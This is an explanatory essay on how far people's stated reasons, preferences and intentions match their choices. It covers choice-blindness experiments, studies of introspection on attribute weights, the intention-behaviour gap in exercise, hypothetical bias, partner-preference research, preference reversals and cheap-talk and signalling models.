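In the stockings study, the researchers could not tell which shoppers had given false reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem with a conjuring trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). An experimenter showed people two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. When they pointed to one, he slid it across the table and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a hidden card to give them the face they had rejected instead.

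The 120 participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% even counting those they later claimed to have noticed. They noticed somewhat more when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but no more when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice swaps choice blindness.

People also gave reasons for choices they had not made. Some reasons fit only the swapped-in face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said he liked dark hair. Others fit only the face originally chosen, as when someone shown a woman who was not smiling praised her smile. Many were too general to assign to either face. Raters who did not know which reasons followed a swap found no difference between those reasons and the others in emotion, detail or certainty.

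Politeness probably doesn't explain why people didn't mention the swap. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled it out, although an embarrassed participant might stay polite in an interview too. More convincing evidence comes from a later experiment in *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011), where people saw the same pairs of faces a second time. They chose the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but returned to their original choice only 56% of the time after a swap. Someone who had noticed the swap and kept quiet would have had little reason to change her mind about the faces.

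The 93% shows that people had fairly stable preferences, at least during the experiment, and that their choices normally reflected them. They were bad at checking that they had received the face they chose, and at explaining their supposed choice. Choice blindness is therefore better evidence that people's stated reasons are unreliable than that their preferences are.

But the swaps also changed the preferences. This fits Bem's account well, since people who believe they chose a face may infer that they like it. It also fits the idea that arguing for a choice commits people to it. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the opposite mistake. People who reached an outcome they wanted by a wrong movement confidently rejected it, and this too changed their later preferences. In both cases, people apparently took their own actions as evidence of what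 they wanted, even when the evidence was misleading.

People may not care much about faces on cards, so Johansson and colleagues also tried the method on tastes and politics. In a supermarket, customers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then secretly gave them the one they had rejected and asked them to try it again and explain their choice. Customers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and fewer than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

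In the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign, researchers secretly altered people's answers to a political questionnaire so that their totals favoured the other side. People noticed only about 20% of the altered answers, and many argued for views they had just rejected. Afterwards, 10% of people switched the coalition they intended to vote for, and another 22% went from firmly supporting one coalition to being undecided. However, the researchers asked about voting intentions immediately after showing people their false totals, so it is unclear how many still felt the same on election day.

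Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler signs that people were making up their reasons. They recorded another 80 people and compared their reasons for real and swapped choices, counting hesitations, laughter, specific details, positive adjectives and many other features. When people talked for about a minute, they used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. But only two of more than fifty such comparisons were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Neither difference appeared in the reasons recorded for the 2005 experiment.

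Fluency and confidence are poor evidence that people's explanations of their choices are true. If people explain choices they didn't make as confidently as choices they did, the likelihood ratio for a confident explanation is close to 1. This doesn't show that people invent most of their reasons, even for choices they really made. Two honest witnesses to an accident may sound exactly alike when one remembers it correctly and the other doesn't.

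### When people report their choices accurately

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people how much each of several visible features had mattered over a long series of choices, rather than asking about a single choice or a hidden influence.

Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had combined the attributes. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices and compared the results with the participants' reports.

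The standard model multiplies each attribute's score, x, by the weight, w, that a person gives it, and adds up the results:

value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

In an example with only two attributes, a person gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Home A is worth 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715 to this person and Home B is worth 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555, so the model predicts that they will choose Home A. Someone who weighted both attributes equally would choose Home B, by 1.4 to 1.1, and someone who considered only size would choose Home A.

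One choice reveals little about how a person chose, but from 100 choices a computer can estimate both how much weight the person gave each attribute and the method they used. The researchers allowed for three shortcuts: using only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts, and noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only about 40% of people used no shortcuts. Earlier researchers had assumed that nobody used them, so they probably underestimated how well people knew their own weights.

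The reported weights were close to the fitted ones. The table gives the average correlation within individuals. It also gives the average without people who relied on a single attribute, because they could get a perfect score just by naming it.

| Choices | Average correlation | Without single-attribute choosers | Whole method correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
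| Homes, new set for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

People reported their method much less reliably. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, although about 17% would have been correct by guessing.

Accurate reports don't prove that people observe their own minds, since they could have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. Morris and colleagues compare this to inferring that a song is in your head because you have been humming it, rather than hearing it there. To test this, they showed all of each chooser's choices to another person and paid this observer more for a more accurate report of how the chooser had decided. The choosers got no such bonus, yet the observers' average correlation was lower than theirs, by 0.17 for homes (to about 0.63) and 0.25 for films (to about 0.32).

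This is a much harder test than Nisbett and Bellows set, because these observers saw everything the choosers did. It counts strongly against the idea that people learn how much weight they give each feature only by watching what they choose. It does not refute Carruthers, because the choosers may have been interpreting silent remarks to themselves, such as "too much traffic", which no observer could hear. The observers also did quite well on homes, which means much of what the choosers reported was visible from outside.

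The choosers might also have known about their past homes, or had theories about themselves that strangers did not share. The researchers doubt this is the whole explanation, because observers did no better when they resembled their chooser in ways such as age and background, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report more accurately.

Experts underestimated the correlation. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty did worst, with an average prediction of 0.32. But the experts were right about the method, predicting that 36% of people would report it correctly.

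The conditions favoured the choosers in some ways. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. They also set out the attributes in a table, which people looking for a home or a partner rarely get. Accuracy varied widely, from almost perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate, so people's confidence in their self-knowledge may be a poor guide to its accuracy.

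*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found a similar but looser match with fewer choices. Participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary homes, and then divided 100% among six attributes according to how much each had influenced them. A day or two later, they repeated both tasks with different homes. For each attribute, the researchers correlated people's stated weights with weights estimated from their choices, and the correlations averaged 0.54. These correlations compare different people on one attribute, whereas Morris and colleagues compared nine attributes within each person, so the two results are not directly comparable.

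The study also shows that stated weights can be useful. The weights people stated on the first day predicted 82% of their choices in the second session, when guessing would have got a third right. Weights estimated from their first-day choices predicted 84%. A car dealer could therefore learn nearly as much by asking customers what matters to them as by watching them make 14 choices.

Stated weights were also more stable than estimated ones, with an average correlation between the two sessions of 0.76, compared with 0.47 for estimated weights. The researchers attribute much of the difference to people applying their preferences inconsistently. But people may instead have remembered what they had said the day before. Or they may have reported a settled view about what ought to matter in a home, as Moran's account would suggest, and not always followed it when choosing.

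### Motives and self-image

People have little reason to hide how much they care about kitchens. They may have more reason to misreport how much they care about others. Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, asked 67 people to make 52 choices between money for themselves and money for a charity. They estimated each person's preference from the equation

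ΔV = s − αc

where s is the amount for the person, c is the amount for the charity, and α is how much the person values a dollar for the charity compared with a dollar for herself. ΔV is how much better the selfish option is for her. If α is 0.5, she would give up $4 for herself so that the charity could have $10, because 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1, but she would not give up $6.

People also reported how much they had wanted each kind of reward. Their reports correlated strongly with the estimates, between 0.83 and 0.90, both for choices involving charity and for those between two gift cards. This was true even of 30 people who reported before making any choices, although they knew they would soon be choosing between these same rewards.

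Carlson and colleagues tested this further in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, with five experiments and 2,191 people. Again, people's reports of how much they wanted different outcomes correlated strongly with the preferences their choices revealed. The reports were also more accurate than independent observers' inferences. In two of the experiments, the researchers changed people's social preferences, and their reports changed accordingly.

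This is close to a direct test of whether people's reports reflect their preferences. Nisbett and Wilson's studies and the first choice-blindness experiment tested people's explanations instead.

They also found that people whose motives deviated from their own standards tended to distort how much they wanted to benefit others. So someone who thinks she should be generous but isn't tends to report her own generosity less reliably than someone who doesn't mind being selfish. Whether such people are deceiving others, or deceiving themselves in a way that has some social use, is a separate question.

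Such a bias can exist alongside a high correlation. Suppose that three people value a dollar for charity at 20, 40 and 60 cents, but report 40, 60 and 80. The correlation is 1, although all three exaggerate. Friends who believed these reports would rank the three correctly but overestimate how generous each of them is. If only the least generous person exaggerates, and reports 50 cents instead of 20, the ranking is also wrong, because that person appears more generous than the one who reports 40.

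### How both sets of results can hold

The older studies asked about influences that people had no reason to suspect, such as the position of a pair of stockings on a table, whereas Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people had looked at 100 times. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real influences were easy to remember and plausible as causes, as the size of a home was. They also expected outsiders to do equally well, which was mostly wrong. But they allowed that people may know what they were paying attention to when an observer does not. For example, someone who looked only at the rent knows that she did, even if she can't observe her mind weighing anything.

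A person can accurately report how much she values a quality while being wrong about whether an item's position affects her choice. Suppose a shopper scores stockings for softness from 0 to 1 and multiplies the score by 0.8, but also unknowingly adds 0.05 to whichever pair is furthest right. If one pair scores 0.7 for softness and another 0.5, the difference is worth 0.16, so she picks the softer pair wherever it lies, and correctly says that she cares about softness. If all the pairs are equally soft, the 0.05 decides every choice, and her answer about softness no longer explains which pair she picks.

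Nisbett and Wilson used identical stockings, so something other than quality had to tip the choice. Morris and colleagues paired homes that differed substantially on every attribute, which left less room for small hidden influences. Most real decisions fall somewhere in between. A hidden influence matters most when the options are close, and people who have just made a close choice may be especially keen to find a reason for it.

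Explaining a single choice is also different from describing a pattern across many. A man may know that he generally likes smiling faces but not know why he picked the fourth one. If someone then hands him the wrong photograph and asks why he chose it, he can easily answer from what he knows about his own tastes or other people's. Choice blindness could therefore occur even in people who know their usual preferences fairly well.

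Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that could bring the two lines of research together. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight people give to different attributes, so researchers could use them to change someone's weights without her expecting it, and then ask her to report the weights she used. If she described the change correctly, her answer would be hard to explain by general beliefs about how people choose homes. If she reported her usual weights, that would suggest that she knows her habits better than her current choices.

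The novelist's friends would therefore do better to ask him what he wants than why he wants it. He probably knows better than they do whether he would rather spend Saturday writing or watching football, particularly if they ask about this Saturday and name both options. They should be more careful if he says he wants to write because he has always loved stories. Most people would consider that a good reason, so he could have come up with it without knowing his real one. They should be especially careful if he says that admiration has nothing to do with it and he thinks it would be shallow to write for admiration.

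## How far stated intentions match later choices

A novelist may truthfully say on Wednesday that he would rather write on Saturday than watch football, and then watch football anyway. Researchers have compared what people say with what they later do in many areas, including exercise, spending and choosing a partner. In all three, people's statements predict what they do or whom they want, but much less well than someone who took them literally would expect.

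### Exercise

The psychologist Paschal Sheeran sorted people into four groups, according to whether they intended to do something and whether they then did it. In 2023, researchers who had pooled 25 samples, with about 29,600 people in all, reported these shares for physical activity:

| | Were active | Were not |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be active | 38.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to be | 4.2% | 26.0% |

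Of the people who intended to be physically active, 47.6% were not. That figure has hardly changed in twenty years. In Sheeran's 2002 review of studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, the median share of people who intended to act but did not was 47% (cited in Prestwich, 2015, *Implementation intentions*). Only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway.

About nine-tenths of the mismatches in the table therefore come from people who meant to exercise and didn't, whom Sheeran calls "inclined abstainers". This is partly because exercise takes effort, so people seldom do it without intending to. For things people do without trying, such as eating another biscuit, most mismatches would presumably come from people who had meant not to.

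The imbalance also makes an intention weaker evidence of later behavior than the lack of one. In the table, about 42% of people overall were active, compared with 54% of those who intended to be and 14% of those who didn't. If someone says he plans to take up running, a friend should think it only a little more likely that he will, but if he says he has no such plan, she can be fairly sure he won't.

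People are more likely to do what they intend when the intention is stronger, but many still don't. In *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?*, Conner and Norman (2024) describe an earlier study of theirs in which people rated their intention to be physically active from 1 to 7. Of those who gave a 5, 28% did the recommended amount of activity, compared with 33% of those who gave a 6 and 51% of those who gave a 7.

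Conner and Norman also asked 392 student members of a university sports centre whether they would exercise there at least three times a week over the next few months. Swipe-card records show that the 127 students who agreed most strongly went 2.91 times a week on average over the next two weeks, compared with 1.44 for all 392. As a group, the keenest students predicted their own behaviour almost exactly. But their visits varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.64, so some must have gone much less often than three times a week and others much more. The manager could therefore use these answers to decide how many staff to hire, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether a particular student will turn up.

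The newest meta-analysis, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025), combined 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between the intention to exercise and exercise itself. Squaring this correlation shows that differences in intention account for roughly 17% of the variation in how much people exercise.

Even this may exaggerate the effect of intentions, because a woman who already swims every week will both intend to swim and go swimming. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. Their later review, *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), reports that strengthening intentions did change behaviour, but that a medium-to-large change in intentions had only a small-to-medium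 effect (0.36 standard deviations).

### Spending

Economists often ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price, such as a cleaner river. Respondents can name any sum, since they won't have to pay it. Hypothetical bias is the difference between such answers and what people do with real money.

Fifer, Rose and Greaves (2014), in *Hypothetical bias in Stated Choice Experiments*, cite three meta-analyses from 2001 to 2005 in which the typical bias ranged from 25% to 300%. At 25%, someone who would actually pay $20 says they would pay $25. The bias tends to be smaller for private goods than for public ones, and smaller when people say what they would pay than when they say what compensation they would accept. But in four studies of travel, drivers tended to pay more to save time than their hypothetical answers implied.

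Most such studies compare averages, which can hide individual errors that cancel out. Fifer and colleagues instead compared each of 148 Sydney motorists' answers with that person's actual driving, which they recorded by GPS for ten weeks. The motorists drove as usual for the first five weeks. For the next five, the researchers gave each motorist a sum of money and deducted a charge for every kilometre, at a rate that depended on speed and time of day. They set the sum so that a motorist who drove as before would have no money left at the end. If the charge were a flat 15 cents a kilometre, for example, someone who drove 1,000 km in the first period would start the second with $150. If he then drove only 600 km, he would pay $90 and keep $60.

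The motorists also took a survey, half of them before the ten weeks and half afterwards. It asked them to choose between their usual trips and cheaper alternatives that involved changes such as fewer trips or less speeding. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much each motorist cared about distance, speed, time and money, and checked whether these estimates fitted what he did when the charges were real. By one of their definitions, a motorist's answers were biased if they implied that he was less than 50% likely to choose his actual driving in the second period over his driving in the first.

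Between one in five and one in two motorists showed hypothetical bias, depending on the definition. The researchers counted mismatches in both directions, so a motorist who indicated in the survey that he wouldn't cut his driving, but then did, could also count as biased.

The higher figure is probably too high, because some of the calculations treated every change in driving as a response to the charges. People also drive less for other reasons, such as when a child is ill or a friend moves away. Nobody answered more than twelve survey questions, so the estimates of what each motorist cared about were uncertain too, and some of the apparent bias is probably due to chance. Still, the study shows that a survey could get the average right while being wrong about many of the respondents.

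### Choosing a partner

In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how desirable 35 traits would be in an ideal partner. Participants then rated their current partner on the same traits or, if they were single, the person they would most like to be with. They also reported their romantic feelings about that person.

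Participants felt more strongly about someone who fit their list of desired traits in a partner, as we would expect if people know what they want. The effect was 0.37, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But when the researchers replaced each person's list with the average list of all participants, the effect was also 0.37. Nearly everyone wants a partner who is loyal, honest and supportive, so a stranger's list would often predict a person's feelings as well as their own list does.

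To find out whether people know what they in particular want, the researchers subtracted each trait's average rating from each person's rating. Suppose a woman gives "religious" a 9 out of 11 and "loyal" a 10, when the averages are 4.8 and 10.1. Only her wish for a religious partner sets her apart. The researchers then tested whether people felt more strongly about partners who were unusual in the ways they had asked for. This effect was 0.19, and it fell to 0.11 after accounting for how well the partner matched what people want on average. When traits were tested one at a time, people who said they cared more about a trait did give it more weight, but the average effect was only 0.04, and the largest, for religiousness, was 0.13.

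People did much better with rental homes in the study by Morris and colleagues, but they were describing choices they had just made from options in a table.

Eastwick and colleagues also ranked the traits by how desirable people said they were and, separately, by how strongly each trait was associated with people's romantic feelings.

| Trait | Rank by what people said | Rank by link with feelings |
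|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1 | 2 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Confident | 17 | 26 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |

Heterosexual women rated a partner's earning potential as more important than heterosexual men did, averaging 8.7 compared with 7.5. But the link between a partner's earning potential and people's feelings about that partner was almost the same, at 0.28 for women and 0.27 for men.

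The second ranking, which the researchers call "revealed preferences", comes from how people described someone they already wanted, not from their choices. Wanting someone can make that person seem sexier or better at almost anything, which may partly explain why "a good lover" ranked first. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they looked at single people separately, and many of those people could presumably only guess how good a lover the person they wanted would be.

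The researchers also tested whether people adjust their ideals to fit the partner they have. They asked a separate group of Americans for their ideals and questioned them again about three and a half months later. Among the 189 who had found a new partner by then, the individual part of their earlier lists predicted their feelings with an effect of 0.24, the same as among people who had stayed with one partner, so these lists were not just descriptions of the partner. Among people who were still single, however, the effect was 0.01, and the researchers can only speculate about why. They expect all these effects to shrink if partners describe themselves instead of being described by someone who may be in love with them.

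### Where the gaps come from

Some people give answers they expect others to approve of, which psychologists call socially desirable answering. This could explain why the women in Eastwick and colleagues' study ranked looks so low. On average, they ranked "attractive", "nice body" and "sexy" 13 places lower than those traits ranked by their link with the women's feelings. For men, the gap was about six places. But women who didn't know how much looks affected them could give the same answers. Researchers could test between these explanations by checking whether women's answers change when they are sure nobody will know which answers are theirs. A change would suggest that they had been seeking approval rather than misjudging themselves.

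According to Sheeran and Webb, intentions predict behaviour better when they come from people's own beliefs about what the act will achieve than when they come from social pressure. They also cite evidence that people are less likely to carry out an intention that supports an identity once others notice the intention, because they feel they already have that identity. The novelist, for example, may feel less need to write the book if his friends already treat him as a writer.

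People who want to look good may not admit that they failed to do what they intended. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly later said that they had not. Some of the others may also have failed to exercise regularly but been too embarrassed to say so. Swipe cards and GPS devices avoid this problem because they don't rely on self-reports.

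People often fail to act on intentions they stated sincerely. One reason is poor forecasting. Students underestimate how long their coursework will take, and people who have just eaten make plans without allowing for how they will feel when hungry. People also forget. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to act on an intention from five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Other people run into obstacles, such as a lack of time or money, or have competing goals. Rhodes (2021), in *Multi-Process Action Control in Physical Activity*, adds that wanting a result is different from wanting to do what produces it. For example, someone can want to be fit without wanting to run.

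Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure intentions and behavior. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, point out that studies often ask whether people intend to exercise regularly over the next six months, and then measure how many minutes they exercised in one week. Someone who had flu that week counts as a failure even if she exercised in the other 25 weeks. It would be better to ask whether she intends to go to this Friday's fitness class, and then see if she goes.

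Asking every day would also show how much intentions change. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, about half of the variation in intentions to be active came from day-to-day changes within the same person rather than differences between people. In another, it was 71%. An accurate answer can therefore be out of date within days. Sheeran and Webb consider stability the best sign that someone will carry out an intention. Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, also found that stability helps, as do expecting to enjoy the activity and having few goals that conflict with it.

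The 47.6% therefore doesn't measure how many people misreport what they want. A woman who forgot her exercise class or couldn't find a babysitter may have reported her wish accurately. Someone who predicts her own behavior badly can still be right about what she wants now. Of these explanations, only socially desirable answering gives a listener much reason to think that someone would have said the same thing without wanting it.

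### What narrows the gaps

The most direct way to get honest answers about spending is to turn the answers into real choices. Researchers can tell people in advance that they will pick one of their answers at random and carry it out, so someone who says she would pay $8 for a jar of honey may have to buy it. This is practical only for things that researchers can sell, which are mostly cheap, and it cannot be used to study marriages. For a new road, researchers can usually do no more than convince people that their answers will influence the decision.

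Another method is to warn people that answers to hypothetical surveys often differ from how people would act. Economists call such a warning "cheap talk", and the evidence for it is mixed. Fifer and colleagues showed one to a random half of their Sydney motorists, along with a request to consider their answers carefully. The message had little effect by itself, though it affected motorists who had not yet experienced the charges more than those who had.

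Asking people how certain they are seems more useful. Fifer and colleagues asked motorists to rate their certainty from 0 to 10, and counted an average of 8 or more as certain. Motorists who were certain after reading the warning were less likely to show hypothetical bias in almost every comparison. In an earlier study of donations, hypothetical answers matched real donations once the researcher dropped answers with a certainty below 8. However, researchers usually set the cut-off at 7 or 8 because those values have tended to make answers match behaviour, so it may not suit other kinds of questions. Dropping the uncertain people also doesn't reveal what they want.

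Other methods try to change what people do rather than what they say. In *From Intention to Enactment*, students with more definite plans to exercise were more likely to report later that they exercised regularly, and so were students with stronger exercise habits. The study did not assign anyone to make plans, so keener students may have planned more. But if planning does help, that suggests many inclined abstainers were sincere, because deciding to go to the gym at six on Tuesday would do little for someone who never wanted to go.

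### When choices mislead

So far, people's actions have been the standard for judging their words. But actions can also mislead us about what people want, and asking them is sometimes more accurate.

Alberini (2019), in *Revealed versus Stated Preferences*, discusses why people are slow to buy energy-saving technology even when it would save them money. A homeowner might turn down insulation that costs $1,000 and should save her $250 a year for ten years. If she believes those figures, her refusal makes financial sense only if she is very impatient, discounting future money by more than about 21% a year. But if she distrusts the installer and expects to save only $125 a year, a discount rate of just over 4% is enough to explain her decision. Or she might be perfectly patient and believe the original figures, but not want builders in her house for two weeks.

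An observer who sees only that she didn't buy the insulation can't tell these explanations apart. Alberini argues that surveys can explore influences that are hard to observe in purchases, such as uncertainty about the savings and disruption to the home. For example, a researcher could ask some people whether they would buy insulation with guaranteed savings, ask others whether they would buy it with a quick installation, and compare how many say yes. Some of those answers will suffer from hypothetical bias, but the researcher couldn't make this comparison from purchase records alone. Alberini also finds that discount rates are difficult to estimate from either surveys or purchases.

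She makes a similar point about safety. Economists estimate how much people value a lower risk of death partly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each give up $500 a year to reduce their risk of dying that year by 1 in 10,000, together they pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. But retired people don't choose between jobs, so economists can't use wages to estimate how they value their safety. Researchers can survey them instead. In a survey, researchers can also ask about risks that take years to do harm, and vary each feature of a risk separately.

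Habit can also make conduct misleading. As people gain experience of an activity, their intentions at first predict their behaviour better, because the intentions become more stable. But Sheeran and Webb report that with still more experience, intentions predict behaviour less well, because people start to act automatically. A man who has bought the same newspaper every morning for twenty years may truthfully say that he no longer likes it, and his purchases then show what he liked when the habit began.

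People can also choose only from the options they have. A tenant who can't insulate her landlord's walls may care as much about saving energy as any homeowner. Eastwick and colleagues note that most of their participants had at least a high school education and many probably had considerable freedom to choose a partner. Where parents choose the spouse, a marriage may show the parents' preferences rather than the couple's.

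Eastwick and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation in places where the law punishes gay and bisexual people. If a gay man there marries a woman and says he is happy, both his actions and his words may hide what he wants. A researcher would then learn very little about him from finding that the two matched perfectly.

### Preferences that form when somebody asks

Sometimes neither words nor conduct match a preference, because the person had not yet formed one. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who described the following pattern in 1971. Consider two bets:

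- The safer bet gives a 90% chance of winning $10.
- The riskier bet gives a 10% chance of winning $90.

Suppose a woman is offered a choice between two bets, each worth $9 on average, and picks the safer one. When asked separately for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $8 for the safer one and $15 for the riskier one.

Her prices contradict her choice. She would rather keep the riskier bet than take $10 for it, and she would rather take $10 than keep the safer bet. To be consistent, she must prefer the riskier bet to the safer one, but she chose the safer one.

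When choosing between two bets, most of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants preferred a high chance of a modest prize, but they asked a higher price for a low chance of a large one. This pattern, called a preference reversal, also appeared among casino patrons playing for real money. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published an experiment designed to show that preference reversals did not matter for economics. To their surprise, they found the same pattern.

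One explanation is that people construct a preference when they need one, and the question affects what they construct. A question about price makes them think about the dollars they could win, so the $90 stands out. A choice between bets makes them think more about their chances. If this is right, the woman had no ranking of the two bets before the experiment that her choice or her prices could reveal. Researchers have offered other explanations, including flaws in how the experiments reward honest prices, but they have not clearly settled on one.

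Reversals also occur when the choices are real rather than hypothetical. The economists Jack Knetsch and John Sinden ran a raffle for a prize. They required half of the participants to pay $2 to stay in it, and exactly 50% of that group paid. They offered the others, who already had a free ticket, $2 to give it up, and 76% refused. If the two groups had valued the tickets alike, only about half of the ticket holders would have refused. So for roughly a quarter of people, whether the ticket was worth $2 seems to have depended on whether they already had it.

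People could still have preferences before anybody asks about them, despite these results. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets are hard to compare because one offers a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. We would expect people to prefer a 90% chance of $10 to a 10% chance of $10, however the question was put. People were also fairly consistent when they chose between the same faces twice, or said on different days what mattered to them in a home. Sheeran and Webb cite evidence that stable intentions help to predict what people do six years later.

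A person can have settled preferences about each part of a choice without having decided how to trade one part against another. The woman always prefers a bigger prize and a better chance of winning, but she may never have considered how much of one she would give up for the other. The novelist may have wanted for years to write a novel and to keep his evenings free, without ever deciding how many evenings he would give up to write. He may decide to give up all of them when a friend asks him at a party, but later, at home with the television on, decide to keep that evening free.

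## When a statement made for its social effect is still informative

When the novelist tells a friend at a party that he will give up all his evenings to write, he also has an audience. His friends admire novelists, so he gains something by saying it whether or not he means it. Some people conclude from cases like his that stated goals are merely signals. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Claiming an admired goal brings approval.
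2. People say what brings them approval.
3. So the claim carries no information about what they want.

The premises are plausible, but they show only that people have a motive for speaking, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The sceptic must also assume that people without the goal gain as much from claiming it as people who have it, and lose no more.

That assumption is often false, because approval is seldom the only result of being believed. A boy who tells his grandmother that he loves chess gets her approval, but he also gets a chess set for his birthday and a game with her every Sunday. He has to sit through those games even if he doesn't enjoy them. Some boys who don't love chess will decide that the approval is worth it, but they are less likely to make the claim than boys who do. The claim is therefore some evidence that a boy loves chess, even if every boy who makes it wants to please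 his grandmother.

The novelist is a harder case because nobody at the party will make him write, and he enjoys the admiration about equally whether or not he wants to write. The sceptic's assumption is therefore close to true of him, though it is false of the boy.

### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows something and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. The listener can learn more when the two want more similar outcomes.

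If a speaker and a listener want exactly the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk*. For example, a diner has no reason to lie to a waiter about wanting soup. If one person can gain only what the other loses, the listener learns nothing she can use, which is why poker players ignore each other's advice. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed this contrast in 1960. Crawford and Sobel later asked what happens when the two people's interests only partly align.

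People with quite different wishes can also tell the truth about them. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe a hunt that succeeds only if everybody joins in. Each person first says whether they will come, and the group sets out only if everyone says yes. For some people, a successful hunt isn't worth the effort. They gain nothing by saying yes, because they wouldn't want to hunt anyway, and people who want to hunt gain nothing by saying no. So everyone answers truthfully and gives up nothing by doing so.

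But this works only if people expect the answers to be informative. People who dismiss all talk of goals may help make it uninformative, because when everyone in a group ignores what the others say, nobody has a reason to answer truthfully, and the others are then right to ignore the answers.

As a case in between, suppose the novelist's sister offers to look after his children while he writes. He would write for somewhere between 0 and 10 hours a week, and she thinks every amount equally likely. She wants to give him exactly the hours he would spend writing, but he wants one hour more for a nap. He minds too much help as much as too little, because he will owe her the same number of hours in return.

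He can't simply tell her the number. If she believed him, he would add an hour. If she expected this and took an hour off, he would add two. But he can credibly say "a little" or "a lot". Suppose she takes "a little" to mean less than 3 hours of writing and "a lot" to mean more, and gives him the average of the range, which is 1.5 hours for "a little" and 6.5 for "a lot":

- If he would write for 2 hours, he wants 3 hours of help. An offer of 1.5 is closer to that than 6.5, so he says "a little".
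- If he would write for 5 hours, he wants 6. An offer of 6.5 is closer, so he says "a lot".
- If he would write for exactly 3 hours, he wants 4, and the two offers are equally far away.

He never gains by choosing the wrong word, even though there is no penalty for doing so and he and his sister want different things. If he wanted only half an hour extra, she could rely on three different answers from him instead of two. If he wanted at least two and a half hours extra, she could learn nothing by asking him.

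Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, a speaker whose words carry no direct penalty or reward always in effect names a range that contains the truth. A vague answer may therefore be the most precise one the listener has reason to believe, rather than a sign of dishonesty.

### Backing a claim with something costly

Sometimes a claim that anyone can make freely conveys no information. A lecturer for MIT OpenCourseWare points out that if a firm asks job applicants how good they are, everyone will say they are good. Applicants therefore need to take a costly action to make the claim credible.

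In 1973, the economist Michael Spence argued that if studying is easier for able people, a degree can show employers who is able, even if it teaches nothing useful for the job. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar explanation for extravagant displays in animals. Peahens can trust a peacock's tail as a sign of strength, he argued, because it is a handicap that a weak male could not survive.

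The novelist could back his claim by taking a Saturday class that requires a chapter a month. Suppose that his friends believe only people who take the class, and that being believed is worth 10 to anyone. The class costs 4 to people who want to write, who enjoy some of it, and 12 to people who don't:

| | Value of being believed | Cost of the class | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to write | 10 | 4 | 6 |
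| Does not want to write | 10 | 12 | −2 |

People who stay at home gain nothing and lose nothing, so only those who want to write enrol. If 30 people out of 100 want to write, all 30 take the class and none of the other 70 do. Enrolling therefore raises the probability that someone wants to write from 30% to 100%, whereas just saying so raised it only to 39% in the earlier example.

None of the 30 would take this class without an audience, since it would cost them 4 and bring them nothing. They take it only for its effect on their friends, who can still rely on it completely.

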